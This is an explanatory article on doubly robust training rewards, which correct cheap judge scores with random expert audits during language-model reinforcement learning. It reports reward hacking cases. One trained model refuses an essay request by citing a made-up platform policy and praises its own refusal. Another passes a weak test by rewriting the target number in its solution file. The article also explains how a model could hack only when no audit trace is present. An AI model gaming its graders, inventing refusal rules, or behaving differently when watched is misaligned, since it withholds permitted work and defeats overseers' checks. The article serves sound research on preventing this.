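# Doubly robust training rewards: cheap judge scores corrected by random expert checks

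## Why training rewards come from cheap judges and few expert checks

A doubly robust training reward scores an AI model's outputs during training when trustworthy scores are expensive. An automated judge scores every output, and an expert checks a small random sample. For each checked output, the trainer subtracts the judge's score from the expert's, scales up the difference to account for the unchecked outputs, and adds it to the judge's score. On average, the result equals the expert's verdict, even if the judge is wrong. Statisticians worked out the arithmetic for surveys decades ago, and the experiments that use it to train language models date from 2026.

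The judge can be a language model with grading instructions, a reward model (a network trained to predict ratings) or a weak automatic test. The expert can be a human specialist or a slow, thorough test. In most experiments, a stronger program replaces the human.

### How a reward changes a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and writes by drawing one word or piece of a word at a time. Reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities. The trainer has the model write several outputs for a prompt and gives each a numerical reward. The trainer then adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with higher rewards than usual become more likely and the others less likely. The adjusted model writes new outputs, and the cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. The trainer doesn't show the model correct answers in this phase, so the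 model learns only from the rewards.

A rule of this kind is a policy gradient, "policy" being the field's word for the model that chooses the outputs. The basic version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

∇J(θ) = E[ (r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, and J(θ) is the average reward the model earns with them. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction to move the weights to raise a quantity fastest. A prompt is x, an output is y, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y given x. The reward is r(x, y), and the baseline b(x) is a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the output. E is the average over prompts and the model's outputs. Trainers can't compute that average exactly, so each training step estimates it from a batch of outputs and moves the weights slightly in the estimated direction. The textbook *Reinforcement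 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the name REINFORCE as an acronym for the factors in the update, which are a step size, the reward minus a baseline, and the gradient term.

The difference r(x, y) − b(x) is the advantage. Suppose a model writes four outputs for one prompt, and they receive rewards of 8, 5, 5 and 2. A common baseline for each output is the mean reward of the other outputs for the same prompt. The best output has a baseline of 4, so its advantage is +4. The two middle outputs get 0, and the worst gets 2 − 6 = −4. Training therefore raises the probability of the best output, lowers that of the worst, and leaves the other two alone. Without the baseline, training would push all four up, and the better ones would pull ahead only over many samples. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) names the resulting high variance as the significant drawback of plain REINFORCE.

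Subtracting a baseline b(x) doesn't change the average gradient. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so the average of ∇ log π(y | x) is the gradient of a constant, which is zero, and multiplying it by b(x) leaves it zero. The baseline for an output has to be independent of that output's own reward, as *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) states explicitly, so the mean in the example runs over the *other* outputs.

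The formula is also linear in the reward, and everything that follows depends on this. If the trainer replaces r with a noisier number that has the same average for each output, the average update stays the same and only its variance increases. A reward that is wrong on average can change the direction of the average update, and more data will not correct that error.

### What it would cost to ask the expert every time

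In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, of four to eight billion weights, in batches of 1,024 for up to 1,200 steps. A 1,200-step run produces at least 1.2 million outputs to score. An expert who spent five minutes on each would need about 100,000 hours, or fifty working years. The run took around 120 hours, so each batch of about a thousand outputs had to be scored within about six minutes.

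Collecting the verdicts beforehand does not solve this. One set of labelled pictures can train any number of image classifiers, because the pictures stay the same, but a language model's outputs change as it trains. In an undated essay, *Efficient feedback*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that ratings are specific to the system whose answers were rated, so people have to keep supplying new ones throughout training. He considered this expense a serious obstacle to research on controlling AI, since many of the approaches he favoured need a lot of human interaction.

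Some tasks don't have this problem. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution at almost no cost. No such program exists for an essay, a legal memo or a medical explanation, so a judge is usually used instead.

### What happens with a judge alone

Suppose an expert would score the four outputs 8, 5, 5 and 2. The judge gives the first three the same scores, but a trick in the last output leads it to give a 9. That output's advantage rises from −4 to 9 − 6 = +3, while the best output's advantage drops from +4 to about +1.7 because the 9 raises its baseline. Training now most strongly reinforces the output the expert would score lowest, so the next batch will contain more outputs like it, and the judge will reward those too.

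Reward hacking occurs when training raises the judge's score through outputs that the expert would reject. Each such output is called a hack. The model doesn't have to intend to exploit the judge. If it happens to produce an output that scores well because of a flaw in the judge, the policy gradient makes similar outputs more likely.

The study by Liu and colleagues shows this happening under controlled conditions. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the expert and labelled about 164,000 training examples, which the researchers used to train smaller judges to give scores from 0 to 9. They then used each judge as the only source of reward and had gpt-oss-120b grade the resulting models on 1,000 prompts held out from training. With judges that gave a score directly, without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually reached the judge's top score of 9, while their grades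 from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for straying too far from the original model prevented it.

These judges did well on the usual test, which measures agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a standard scale where 100 is perfect. The largest judge scored 88. Grading guidelines written by gpt-oss-120b raised its score to 90, but the models trained on the improved judge still hacked it. High agreement on a fixed set of outputs is weak evidence of agreement on the outputs that emerge during training, because training pushes models toward outputs on which the judge and the expert disagree.

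Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring earned high marks from both the judge and gpt-oss-120b, but the researchers found that these marks were misleading when they read the outputs. One model, asked for an essay on personal habits, refused by citing a platform policy it had made up, then added a note praising its own refusal. All 100 outputs the researchers inspected followed this pattern. Rewriting the grading prompt to target this behavior did not help. The same model also beat its reference opponent about 90% of the time on a public creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

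The second result matters for any method that relies on expert checks. If the trainers had sent a random sample of outputs to gpt-oss-120b for correction, it would have confirmed the fake refusals. Correction can only make the reward as accurate as the expert's verdicts, so the expert has to be a person or model that the trick does not fool. Even then, the judge's scores alone cannot reveal the error, so someone has to pay for at least some expert verdicts.

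### The direction of full expert scoring, at a fraction of the price

Having the expert check a random 5% of the outputs, and learning from those alone, would save money. The update would point the right way on average, but it would be very noisy, and the other 95% of the outputs would go unused. With eight outputs per prompt, as in the study above, two prompts in three would have no checked output, and only about one in seventeen would have the two or more needed to compare checked answers with each other.

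The doubly robust reward therefore aims to keep the average direction that full expert scoring would give while using expert verdicts on only a small share of responses. The judge's scores provide the detail on the rest. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) trained a language model on arithmetic with a reward model that had an exploitable flaw. With the flawed reward alone, accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.32. With the corrected reward and checks on 5% of responses, it reached 0.98, the same as with a check on every response.

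Arithmetic is an easy case because each answer is indisputably right or wrong. Even checking only 5% of outputs can take a lot of expert time. In a run of 1.2 million outputs, that is about 60,000 verdicts, or 5,000 hours at five minutes each. A company could staff that, but it usually couldn't staff the 100,000 hours needed to check every output in a single run.

### From surveys to reinforcement learning

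Statistical offices have long had the same difficulty, because they want a total over a whole population and measuring each member properly costs money. *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (de Waal and Scholtus, 2023) traces the first half of the solution to a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, which gives each sampled unit a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection. If an office wants the number of employees in a thousand firms, a sampled firm that had a one in twenty chance of being visited counts twenty times, and a large firm that had a one in two chance counts twice. The estimated total is right on average even when the chances differ between firms, provided that the office knows every chance and none is zero.

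An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a particular sample. If the sample happens to include two or three unusually big firms, weighting each by twenty inflates the total. In 1976 Claes Cassel, Carl-Erik Särndal and Jan Wretman published a remedy for offices that have a rough prediction for every unit, for instance from an old register. Their difference estimator adds up the predictions for the whole population and corrects the sum with the weighted errors found in the sample. Suppose the register predicts 50,000 employees in all. The office visits fifty firms and finds 120 fewer employees there than the register predicted. Weighted by twenty, the shortfall is 2,400, so the corrected estimate is 47,600.

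*Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) restates that the estimator is unbiased however poor the predictions are, so long as they do not depend on the sample. Poor predictions reduce precision, and with a poor enough predictor the noise approaches that of the 1952 method. According to de Waal and Scholtus, this line of theory was originally meant to reduce variance, but statistical offices now use such estimators more often to correct for nonresponse, where the choice of model can be crucial. The same would hold for a training run whose experts skipped the awkward cases.

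The idea has resurfaced under several names. Machine-learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference (PPI) when they use it to estimate an average from many model predictions and a few trusted labels. The title of *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) states that the two methods are the same. The name "doubly robust" comes from statistical work on incomplete data from the 1990s onward. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to problems such as internet advertising, where a website learns whether a visitor clicked on the ad it showed but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. A model that predicts the missing clicks tends to be biased. Weighting each recorded click by the inverse of the probability that its ad was shown removes the bias but brings a large variance. The doubly robust estimator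 starts from the prediction and corrects it wherever a real click record exists. It is called "doubly" robust because it is unbiased if either the predictions or the probabilities are accurate. Unlike most users of the method, a trainer who draws the expert checks at random knows the probabilities exactly, because the trainer sets them.

In AI, the starting point is Christiano's 2016 writing on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, where the learner sees its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes (an episode is one complete attempt at a task), yet its performance on all of them counts. A learner could ignore the episodes without a reward, but it would then learn very slowly. Christiano hoped to speed up learning by using cheap stand-ins for the reward as hints, while still optimising the expensive reward. This is appealing in practice because evaluating every episode can be expensive.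 If an evaluation costs ten times as much as running the model, the trainer has to evaluate fewer than one episode in ten to spend less on evaluation than on running the model.

*Efficient feedback* proposes stretching the expensive ratings by training an evaluator to predict them while the evaluator trains the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a similar approach works. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, a network learned to predict their preferences, and the agent trained on the network's predictions. It learned Atari games and simulated robot movement with human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. In that design, human judgements affect the reward only through the network, so the network's errors go into the training uncorrected. The doubly robust reward also uses a cheap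 predictor, but it includes the expert's verdict in the reward for each output the expert checks.

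## How the corrected reward is built

The corrected reward for an output is its judge score plus a correction that applies only if the expert has checked that output:

R = g + (V/p)(Y − g)

The judge gives an output the score g, and the expert's verdict on it is Y. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1 in the examples below. The audit probability p is the chance that the output goes to the expert, and the audit indicator V is 1 if the expert checked it and 0 otherwise. The residual Y − g is negative when the judge scored too high.

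For an unchecked output the second term is zero, so the reward is g and the trainer doesn't need Y. For a checked output the trainer multiplies the residual by 1/p before adding it, to make up for similar errors in unchecked outputs. Suppose p is 0.2 and the judge gives 0.8 to five similar hacks that the expert would score 0. On average the expert checks one of the five. That one gets 0.8 + 5 × (0 − 0.8) = −3.2 and the other four keep 0.8, so the rewards add up to 0, the same total as if the expert had scored all five. The correction also works for good outputs that the judge underrates. If the judge gives 0.6 to five outputs that deserve 1 and the expert checks one, that one gets 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.6, the others keep 0.6, and the total is 5.

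The estimator of Dudík and colleagues has much the same form, but in place of V/p it has the probability that the new policy would choose an action (such as showing a certain ad) divided by the probability that the old policy chose it. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) applies the formula with random human checks to language-model agents and averages the results to estimate how often an agent succeeds. Training instead uses each R separately, as the reward for one output.

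### One training step

Wang gives the procedure as Algorithm 3, written for agents that take several actions before the outcome is known. For a language model that writes one response per prompt, a training step runs as follows:

1. The model writes a batch of outputs.
2. The judge scores every output, and the trainer records the scores.
3. For each output, the trainer tosses a weighted coin that comes up "check" with probability p.
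4. The expert evaluates the outputs whose coins came up "check" and returns a verdict on each.
5. The trainer computes R for every output and subtracts a baseline to get the advantage.
6. The trainer updates the model with the policy gradient and can then retrain the judge on the new verdicts, for use in later batches.

In Wang's arithmetic experiment, the model wrote eight answers to each of 16 prompts per step, for a total of 128. Each answer had a 5% chance of being audited, so there were six or seven checks per step on average.

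The trainer has to record the judge scores before using the verdicts. If the trainer retrained a flexible judge on the new verdicts before scoring the batch, the judge could memorise them. The residuals of the checked outputs would then shrink to zero, so they could not correct any errors that remained in the scores of the unchecked outputs.

Expert verdicts on other outputs can safely improve the judge's predictions. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) fits the prediction to earlier checks and fixes it before randomly deciding whether to check the current case. Its simplest version adds a constant to a multiple of the judge's score and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. If the score is uninformative, the fit can give it little weight. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* divides a set of episodes into groups and predicts the outcomes in each group with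 a model fitted to the other groups.

In step 6 the trainer treats R as a fixed number. In Wang's agents, the judge is part of the same network as the policy, so the update could otherwise change the judge scores inside the reward as well as the probabilities of the outputs.

### A batch of ten outputs

The table shows one step for ten outputs to the same prompt, with p = 0.2. The coin flips select A, a hack, and B, a good answer that the judge underrated. Each output's baseline is the mean reward of the other nine.

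| Output | Judge score g | Verdict Y | Corrected reward R | Advantage with judge alone | Advantage with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | −3.2 | +0.28 | −3.94 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 2.6 | +0.06 | +2.50 |
| C | 0.9 | unchecked | 0.9 | +0.39 | +0.61 |
| D | 0.8 | unchecked | 0.8 | +0.28 | +0.50 |
| E | 0.7 | unchecked | 0.7 | +0.17 | +0.39 |
| F | 0.5 | unchecked | 0.5 | −0.06 | +0.17 |
| G | 0.4 | unchecked | 0.4 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
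| H | 0.3 | unchecked | 0.3 | −0.28 | −0.06 |
| I | 0.3 | unchecked | 0.3 | −0.28 | −0.06 |
| J | 0.2 | unchecked | 0.2 | −0.39 | −0.17 |

With the judge alone, training would have made the hack, A, more likely and barely changed the probability of B. The corrected reward strongly lowers A's probability and strongly raises B's. But if D uses the same trick as A, its advantage is still positive, and even larger than before, because the two corrections together lower the baseline for every unchecked output. A single step can therefore reinforce an unchecked hack. The correction works on average over many steps, in which the coin flips select hacks like D for checking one time in five.

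Both checked outputs have rewards outside the range from 0 to 1. With p = 0.2, the reward can be as low as −4 (the judge gives 1 and the expert gives 0) or as high as 5 (the judge gives 0 and the expert gives 1). In general the limits are 1 − 1/p and 1/p, so if experts check 5% of outputs, the limits are −19 and 20.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model was trained on arithmetic puzzles. The judge was a weak test that the model could pass by rewriting the target number in its own solution file. An output that passed received 1.2, and a well-formed failure received 0.2. The researchers wanted a caught hack to count as −0.8, worse than an honest failure, and checked 28% of the passing outputs with a stronger test. A caught hack therefore received 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94, while all other rewards lay between 0 and 1.2. They didn't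 check outputs that failed the weak test, because the stronger test would have rejected those too and the residual would have been zero.

If verdicts are 0 or 1, cutting such rewards back to the normal range of 0 to 1 would undo the weighting completely. The corrected reward for a checked output is never above 0 when the verdict is 0 and never below 1 when the verdict is 1, so cutting it back leaves just the verdict.

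### The judge's part of the update and the expert's

Because the policy gradient is linear in the reward, the update splits into two sums. Let sᵢ stand for ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ), the direction in which the weights have to move to make output i more likely. For a batch of N outputs, and leaving out the baseline, the estimated gradient is:

(1/N) Σ gᵢ sᵢ (over all outputs) + (1/N) Σ [(Yᵢ − gᵢ)/p] sᵢ (over checked outputs)

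The first sum is the update that training on the judge alone would make. The second estimates the difference between that update and the one that training on expert scores for every output would make. Subtracting a group's mean reward preserves this split, because the mean is also linear. Li and colleagues prove that with advantages computed this way, weighted random checks give the same expected gradient as checking every output that passes the weak test. Dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks this equality.

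The model learns from unchecked outputs through the first sum. In the table, C has an advantage of +0.61 and J has −0.17, although the expert has seen neither. The gap between them is 0.78, the same as with the judge alone. When the expert checks 5% of outputs, the other 95% contribute only their judge scores and their share of the baseline. Where the judge ranks outputs correctly, the model gets that information without any expert time. If the judge agreed with the expert on everything, every residual would be zero, and each step would be identical to one with full expert scoring. If the judge gave every output the same score, the first sum would average to zero, and the model would learn only from the checks.

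Where the judge is wrong, the second sum has to cancel part of the first. It can do this even for hacks that nobody caught, because all outputs come from the same weights, and an update that makes output A less likely usually makes similar outputs less likely too.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) estimates the two parts separately for a judge that only accepts or rejects: the gradient of the acceptance rate, from all outputs, and the gradient of the hack rate, from the accepted outputs that the expert checked, each weighted by 1/p. Subtracting the second from the first estimates the gradient of genuine success. The paper's own method, PAC, differs from the corrected reward in that it removes the hack gradient's component along the acceptance gradient, so that, to a first approximation, the correction doesn't change how often the judge accepts outputs.

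A trainer can also apply only part of the correction, which reduces noise but leaves some of the judge's bias. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines judge and expert gradients with two adjustable weights. One setting gives the doubly robust gradient, which applies the full correction.

### Four rewards that are easy to confuse with it

Several other rewards combine judge scores with expert verdicts or learn from a few verdicts. The table shows each reward's value and its average for a given output. The last two columns use p = 0.2 and the two kinds of output from before: a hack with g = 0.8 and Y = 0, and an underrated answer with g = 0.6 and Y = 1. The symbol ĝ is the prediction of a reward model fitted to earlier verdicts.

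| Reward | If unchecked | If checked | Average | Hack | Underrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected reward | g | g + (Y − g)/p | Y | 0 | 1 |
| Audit-only reward | 0 | Y/p | Y | 0 | 1 |
| Naive substitution | g | Y | pY + (1 − p)g | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Refitted reward model alone | ĝ | ĝ | ĝ | depends on the fit | depends on the fit |
| Uncertainty routing | g | Y | g if the judge is confident, Y if not | 0.8 or 0 | 0.6 or 1 |

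The **audit-only reward** is the corrected reward with g set to 0. At p = 0.2, a good answer earns 5 if the expert checks it. A bad answer that the expert checks earns 0, and so does every unchecked answer. Like the corrected reward, this reward is right on average, so the reason to add a judge is to reduce noise.

**Naive substitution** uses the verdict where there is one and the judge score elsewhere. This keeps every reward in the normal range, but each verdict corrects only its own output, so the judge's errors on the rest stay in the average. In the example, the underrated answer averages only 0.04 more than the hack, and the order reverses when the audit probability falls below one in six. At 5%, the hack averages 0.76 and the better answer 0.62, so training favours the hack however long it runs. Frankel and colleagues describe the same flaw in a common semi-supervised learning method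 that pools human labels with machine-made ones and gives every example equal weight. The result is biased unless the machine's labels are perfect.

The trainer can instead refit a reward model to the expert verdicts collected so far and use its predictions as the whole reward, much as Christiano and colleagues did for Atari games. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) calls the equivalent in policy evaluation the direct method. The random choice of which answers experts check adds no noise to these rewards, but nothing corrects the reward model's errors.

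A refitted model can still serve as g in the corrected reward, where new verdicts keep correcting it. Wang tried this in the arithmetic experiment, where one version of the corrected reward grouped answers by the number of operations in the problem and by judge score, then used earlier verdicts to adjust the scores in each group.

The trainer can also use **uncertainty routing**, which sends the expert only the cases where the judge's score is uncertain. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, with a small reward model as the judge and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the expert. The reward model compares two responses to a prompt and returns an estimated difference in reward, along with a measure of uncertainty that rises with distance from its training data. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the system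 uses the reward model's estimate. If it is above the threshold, DeepSeek-R1 picks the better response or declares a tie, and the system converts that result into a reward difference. The advantage of a response is the average of its reward differences from the other responses to the same prompt.

The researchers compared sending uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. On RM-Bench, a test of nearly 12,000 comparisons, the reward model alone picked the better response 68.0% of the time. Sending 44% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 81.9% with uncertain pairs and to 77.1% with random ones. DeepSeek-R1 alone reached 88.1%. In training, the differences were smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the model's win rate was 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training with the reward model alone. It reached 29.8% when about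 18% of the pairs were sent to DeepSeek-R1 because they were uncertain, and 28.5% when a similar number were sent at random.

This is good evidence that a judge's uncertainty helps find its errors. It is weak evidence about how routing compares with the corrected reward, because the random arm also used a form of naive substitution, replacing the reward model's estimates without any weighting.

Routing also misses errors that the reward model makes confidently. RM-Bench's hard comparisons test whether a judge is misled by writing style. With the same 44% of all pairs routed, accuracy on the hard ones was 65.3%, against 78.9% for DeepSeek-R1 alone. So on at least one hard pair in eight, the reward model chose wrongly and the pair was not routed. A new trick may look unfamiliar enough to trigger a check, but one that resembles good answers from the judge's training data may not. Its audit probability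 is then zero, and weighting cannot correct the error.

Random checks on the confident cases would close this gap. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a protocol in which a cheap screener flags answers it classifies as wrong. An expensive reviewer checks every flagged answer and a random sample of the unflagged ones, each chosen with the same fixed probability. The trainer then weights each result by the inverse of that answer's chance of review. Some errors can still reach the reviewer even if the screener never flags anything.

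## When the corrected reward is unbiased

Averaged over the random choice of whether an expert checks an output, the corrected reward equals the expert's verdict, though any single reward rarely does. The average is correct however bad the judge is, as long as the trainer sets up the checks properly.

### The proof

With probability p the expert checks the output, and the reward is g + (Y − g)/p. With probability 1 − p the reward is g. Holding the output and its verdict fixed, the average over the coin toss is:

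E[R | output, Y] = p · [g + (Y − g)/p] + (1 − p) · g = Y

The policy gradient multiplies R − b, the reward minus the baseline, by s = ∇ log π(y | x). Since s is fixed once the model has written the output, the coin toss affects only R:

E[(R − b) · s | output, Y] = (Y − b) · s

The right-hand side is what a trainer with an expert verdict on every output would use. Its average over prompts and outputs is the gradient of the average expert verdict. Wang states both results as Proposition 25, for baselines that don't depend on the model's choice of output. If the baseline is the mean corrected reward of the prompt's other outputs, it also varies with the coin tosses for those outputs. Averaged over the tosses, it equals the mean of their verdicts, so the result still holds.

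The equality holds for each output separately, which is necessary for training. Correcting only the overall average is easier but not enough. Suppose a hack has a judge score of 0.8 and an expert verdict of 0, while a good answer has a score of 0.6 and a verdict of 1. The judge's mean is 0.7 and the expert's is 0.5, so subtracting 0.2 from both scores corrects the mean. But the hack would still get 0.6 and the good answer 0.4, so training would favour the hack.

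The proof covers one update from the model's current weights. The corrected reward is noisy, so that update will differ from the one full expert scoring would have made. The next batch then comes from a slightly different model, so even unbiased updates can lead to a different final model.

### Five premises and how they fail

**Every output has some chance of a check.** If the experts refuse to read responses longer than 2,000 words, those responses have p = 0 and always receive g, and checks on shorter responses don't correct them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* requires a positive audit probability for every response the judge accepts. A trainer can safely set p to 0 only where the residual is certain to be zero, as it was for the puzzle solutions that failed the weak test in Li and colleagues' experiment. A tiny positive p is enough for the proof, but it makes the rare corrections very large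 and the reward very noisy.

In a simulated example from *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, the expert labels needed to correct the judge were missing for a fifth of an agent's episodes. The remaining data could only narrow the agent's success rate to between 0.445 and 0.645. The true rate was 0.525, but extrapolating from short episodes gave 0.431, which is outside that range.

**The coin toss is independent of the output and the verdict, given the recorded probability.** The simplest safeguard is to toss the coin after the model has written its output. If the toss comes first and leaves a trace, such as a longer time limit for episodes marked for review, the model can learn to hack only when the trace is absent. The true probability of auditing a hack is then zero, although the recorded probability is 5%.

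The audit probability may depend on anything the trainer knows before the expert looks, such as the output's length or judge score, provided that the trainer records the probability. The corrected reward can be biased if the experts also influence which outputs get checked. Suppose the judge gives every output 0.8, half of the outputs are good, and the trainer records p = 0.2 for each. The experts avoid outputs that look tedious to refute, so they check 30% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The corrected reward for a bad output then averages 0.8 + (0.1/0.2) × (0 − 0.8) = 0.4 instead of 0, and for a good one it averages 1.1 instead of 1. The experts still check 20% of the outputs overall, so counting the checks would not reveal the bias.

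**The judge's score for an output does not use the expert's verdict on that output.** If a flexible judge is refitted to the new verdicts before scoring, it can memorise them. The residuals on the checked outputs are then zero, so they can't correct the scores for the rest of the batch. If refitting also leaves the scores of the unchecked outputs unchanged, the result is naive substitution, in which verdicts replace the judge's scores only on the checked outputs.

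The bias depends on how much the verdict on an output can change that output's own score. Suppose the trainer shifts all scores by the mean residual of 50 checked outputs. A checked hack with a residual of −0.8 has a weight of 1/50 in that mean. If the other residuals average −0.1 and p is 0.05, the hack's average reward is too high by only about 0.013. Dudík and colleagues allowed this kind of dependence when they trained classifiers. They fitted a linear model of the losses to the same data they used for the correction, because they expected the dependence to be weak and thought that practitioners with scarce data would want to use all of it.

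Cross-fitting avoids the problem without setting any verdicts aside. For 1,000 outputs and about 50 checks, it works as follows:

1. The trainer randomly divides the outputs into five groups of 200 before tossing any coins.
2. After the checks, the trainer leaves out one group and fits the judge to the roughly 40 verdicts in the other four.
3. The fitted judge scores the group that was left out.
4. The trainer repeats this for each group, then computes the corrected rewards from the new scores.

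Each verdict helps to score only the other four groups, so no output's score depends on its own verdict. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* proves that an estimate built this way is exactly unbiased over the random choice of audits, even if the fitted model is wrong.

That proof needs the coin tosses for different outputs to be independent. Suppose instead that the trainer always checks exactly one of two outputs, each with probability one half. The judge scores both 0.8, but the expert would score both 0. If the expert checks the first, its reward is 0.8 + 2 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.8. If the expert checks the second, the trainer refits the judge to that verdict, and the first output's score and reward drop to 0. The first output's average reward is therefore −0.4 instead of 0. If the judge were fixed in advance, the first output's two possible rewards would be −0.8 and 0.8, which average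 to the correct value of 0.

Wang fitted the judge only to verdicts from earlier steps. This is simpler than cross-fitting, but the judge is always slightly out of date for the outputs it scores.

**The expert must be right on average** for R to be an unbiased estimate of the true score. The proof shows only that R is unbiased for the expert's average verdict on an output, including any errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* assumes that audits reveal exact correctness, and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* lists valid human labels among its conditions.

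Some errors do little harm. Wang's framework allows for verdicts of 0 or 1 that are flipped with a known probability η below one half. If η is 0.1 for every output, correct answers average 0.9 and wrong ones average 0.1. Differences between outputs shrink to 80% of their true size, so the average update is 20% shorter but points in the same direction. A trainer who knows η can undo the shrinkage by replacing each verdict Y with (Y − η)/(1 − 2η).

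Errors that depend on the output are more serious. Suppose an expert recognises every honest failure but accepts 30% of polished hacks. The hacks then average 0.3 and the honest failures 0, so training steers the model toward polished hacks over honest failures. More checks would only make the estimate of 0.3 more precise. Errors can also do harm when they cancel across outputs. If an expert overrates long answers and underrates short ones by the same amount, the batch average may be right, but the model will still learn to write longer answers.

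A trainer may have a few verdicts from trusted experts and many more from less reliable reviewers. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar situation in medicine, where a hospital wants to estimate how well a new treatment policy would work from records of patients treated under the old one. Clinicians also predict how some of these patients would have fared under other treatments. These predictions can go into the reward model, which corresponds to the judge, into the weighted correction, or into both.

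If the clinicians' predictions are used only in the reward model, the estimate stays unbiased even when the predictions are systematically wrong. This assumes that the probabilities of the old treatments are known and that the reward model is fitted to separate data. If the predictions are also used in the correction, they bias a treatment's estimate by their average error multiplied by their share of the weight. For example, if the predictions for a treatment are 0.2 too high on average and carry 60% of the weight, its estimated value is 0.12 too high. In experiments on several health-care tasks, including one with real hospital records, using the predictions only in the reward model was the most robust choice. In a training run, the less reliable reviewers' ratings therefore belong in g, and only trusted verdicts should count as Y.

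**The reward must enter the update linearly.** Suppose a trainer keeps only the outputs with a reward above 0.5 and trains the model to imitate them. If experts check each output with probability p = 0.05, a hack that the judge scores at 0.8 and experts score at 0 has the correct average reward of 0. But it keeps its 0.8 whenever it goes unchecked, so it passes the threshold 95% of the time and training reinforces it. Dividing by a group's standard deviation and clipping large updates also break linearity.

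### Two errors that multiply

The recorded audit probability can be wrong. Let q be the probability the trainer records and uses in the formula, and p the true one. Then:

E[R | output, Y] = g + (p/q)(Y − g)

Subtracting Y gives the bias:

bias = (g − Y)(1 − p/q)

The first factor is the judge's error and the second is the relative error in the audit probability. The bias is zero if either factor is zero, which is why the method is called "doubly robust". The table compares the bias of three rewards for an output whose correct reward is 0.5.

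| Judge | Checks | Judge alone | Audit-only reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates by 0.3 | Recorded at 0.05, done at 0.05 | +0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact | Recorded at 0.05, done at 0.04 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Overrates by 0.3 | Recorded at 0.05, done at 0.04 | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.06 |

Dudík and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for the average over many decisions. The judge counts as exact if g equals the expert's average verdict on an output, even if individual verdicts vary randomly.

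In the last row, the experts do 80% of the recorded checks, so the average reward is 80% verdict and 20% judge score. A moderate shortfall spread evenly over all outputs rarely changes which output gets the higher reward. The hack above would get a higher reward than the good answer only if the experts did fewer than one in six of the recorded checks.

Doing more checks than the records show can be worse. Suppose the trainer records a check probability of 0.05 but the experts check 15% of outputs. If the judge overrates an output by 0.3, the corrected reward has a bias of 0.3 × (1 − 3) = −0.6, which is twice the judge's error and in the opposite direction. Once the true probability is more than double the recorded one, the corrected reward has a larger bias than the judge alone.

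If a random number generator selects the outputs and the experts return every verdict, p equals q by design. The bias is then zero with any judge, and the second protection isn't needed.

A simulation in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* illustrates the value of known probabilities. It compared random audits with the common shortcut of measuring a judge's error rates once and using them to correct every agent's success rate. Over 250 repetitions with four agents, the shortcut had a bias of up to 0.245 and never ranked all four agents correctly. Estimates corrected with random audits had a bias below 0.003.

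The shortcut fails because a judge's error rates depend on what it is judging. An analysis of published results from AgentRewardBench, a benchmark of web agents, found that three language-model judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of episodes, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Error rates measured at the start of a training run could go out of date for the same reason, but fresh random checks don't rely on them.

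### When experts skip items

A trainer can choose at random which outputs to send to experts, but can't always make the experts answer. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) reports how many raters were lost in two datasets of human ratings of chatbot conversations. In DICES, 19 of 123 raters (15.4%) were excluded because they failed attention checks. In PRISM, 104 of 1,500 participants (6.9%) filled in a background survey but provided no ratings.

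Adjusting p for the overall return rate can still leave the reward biased when experts return verdicts on some outputs less often than on others. Suppose the trainer sends 5% of outputs to experts, gets back 80% of the verdicts, and so records q = 0.04. The experts return every verdict on the easy three quarters of the outputs but only 20% of those on the awkward quarter. An awkward output then has a true audit probability of 0.01. If it is a hack that the judge overrates by 0.8, its average reward is too high by 0.8 × (1 − 0.01/0.04) = 0.6. The correction removes only a quarter of the judge's error on these outputs, which are the ones that most need expert checks.

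The trainer therefore has to estimate how likely experts are to return a verdict on each kind of output, and those estimates will contain errors. The second protection helps here, because accuracy in either the judge's scores or the estimates limits the damage from errors in the other.

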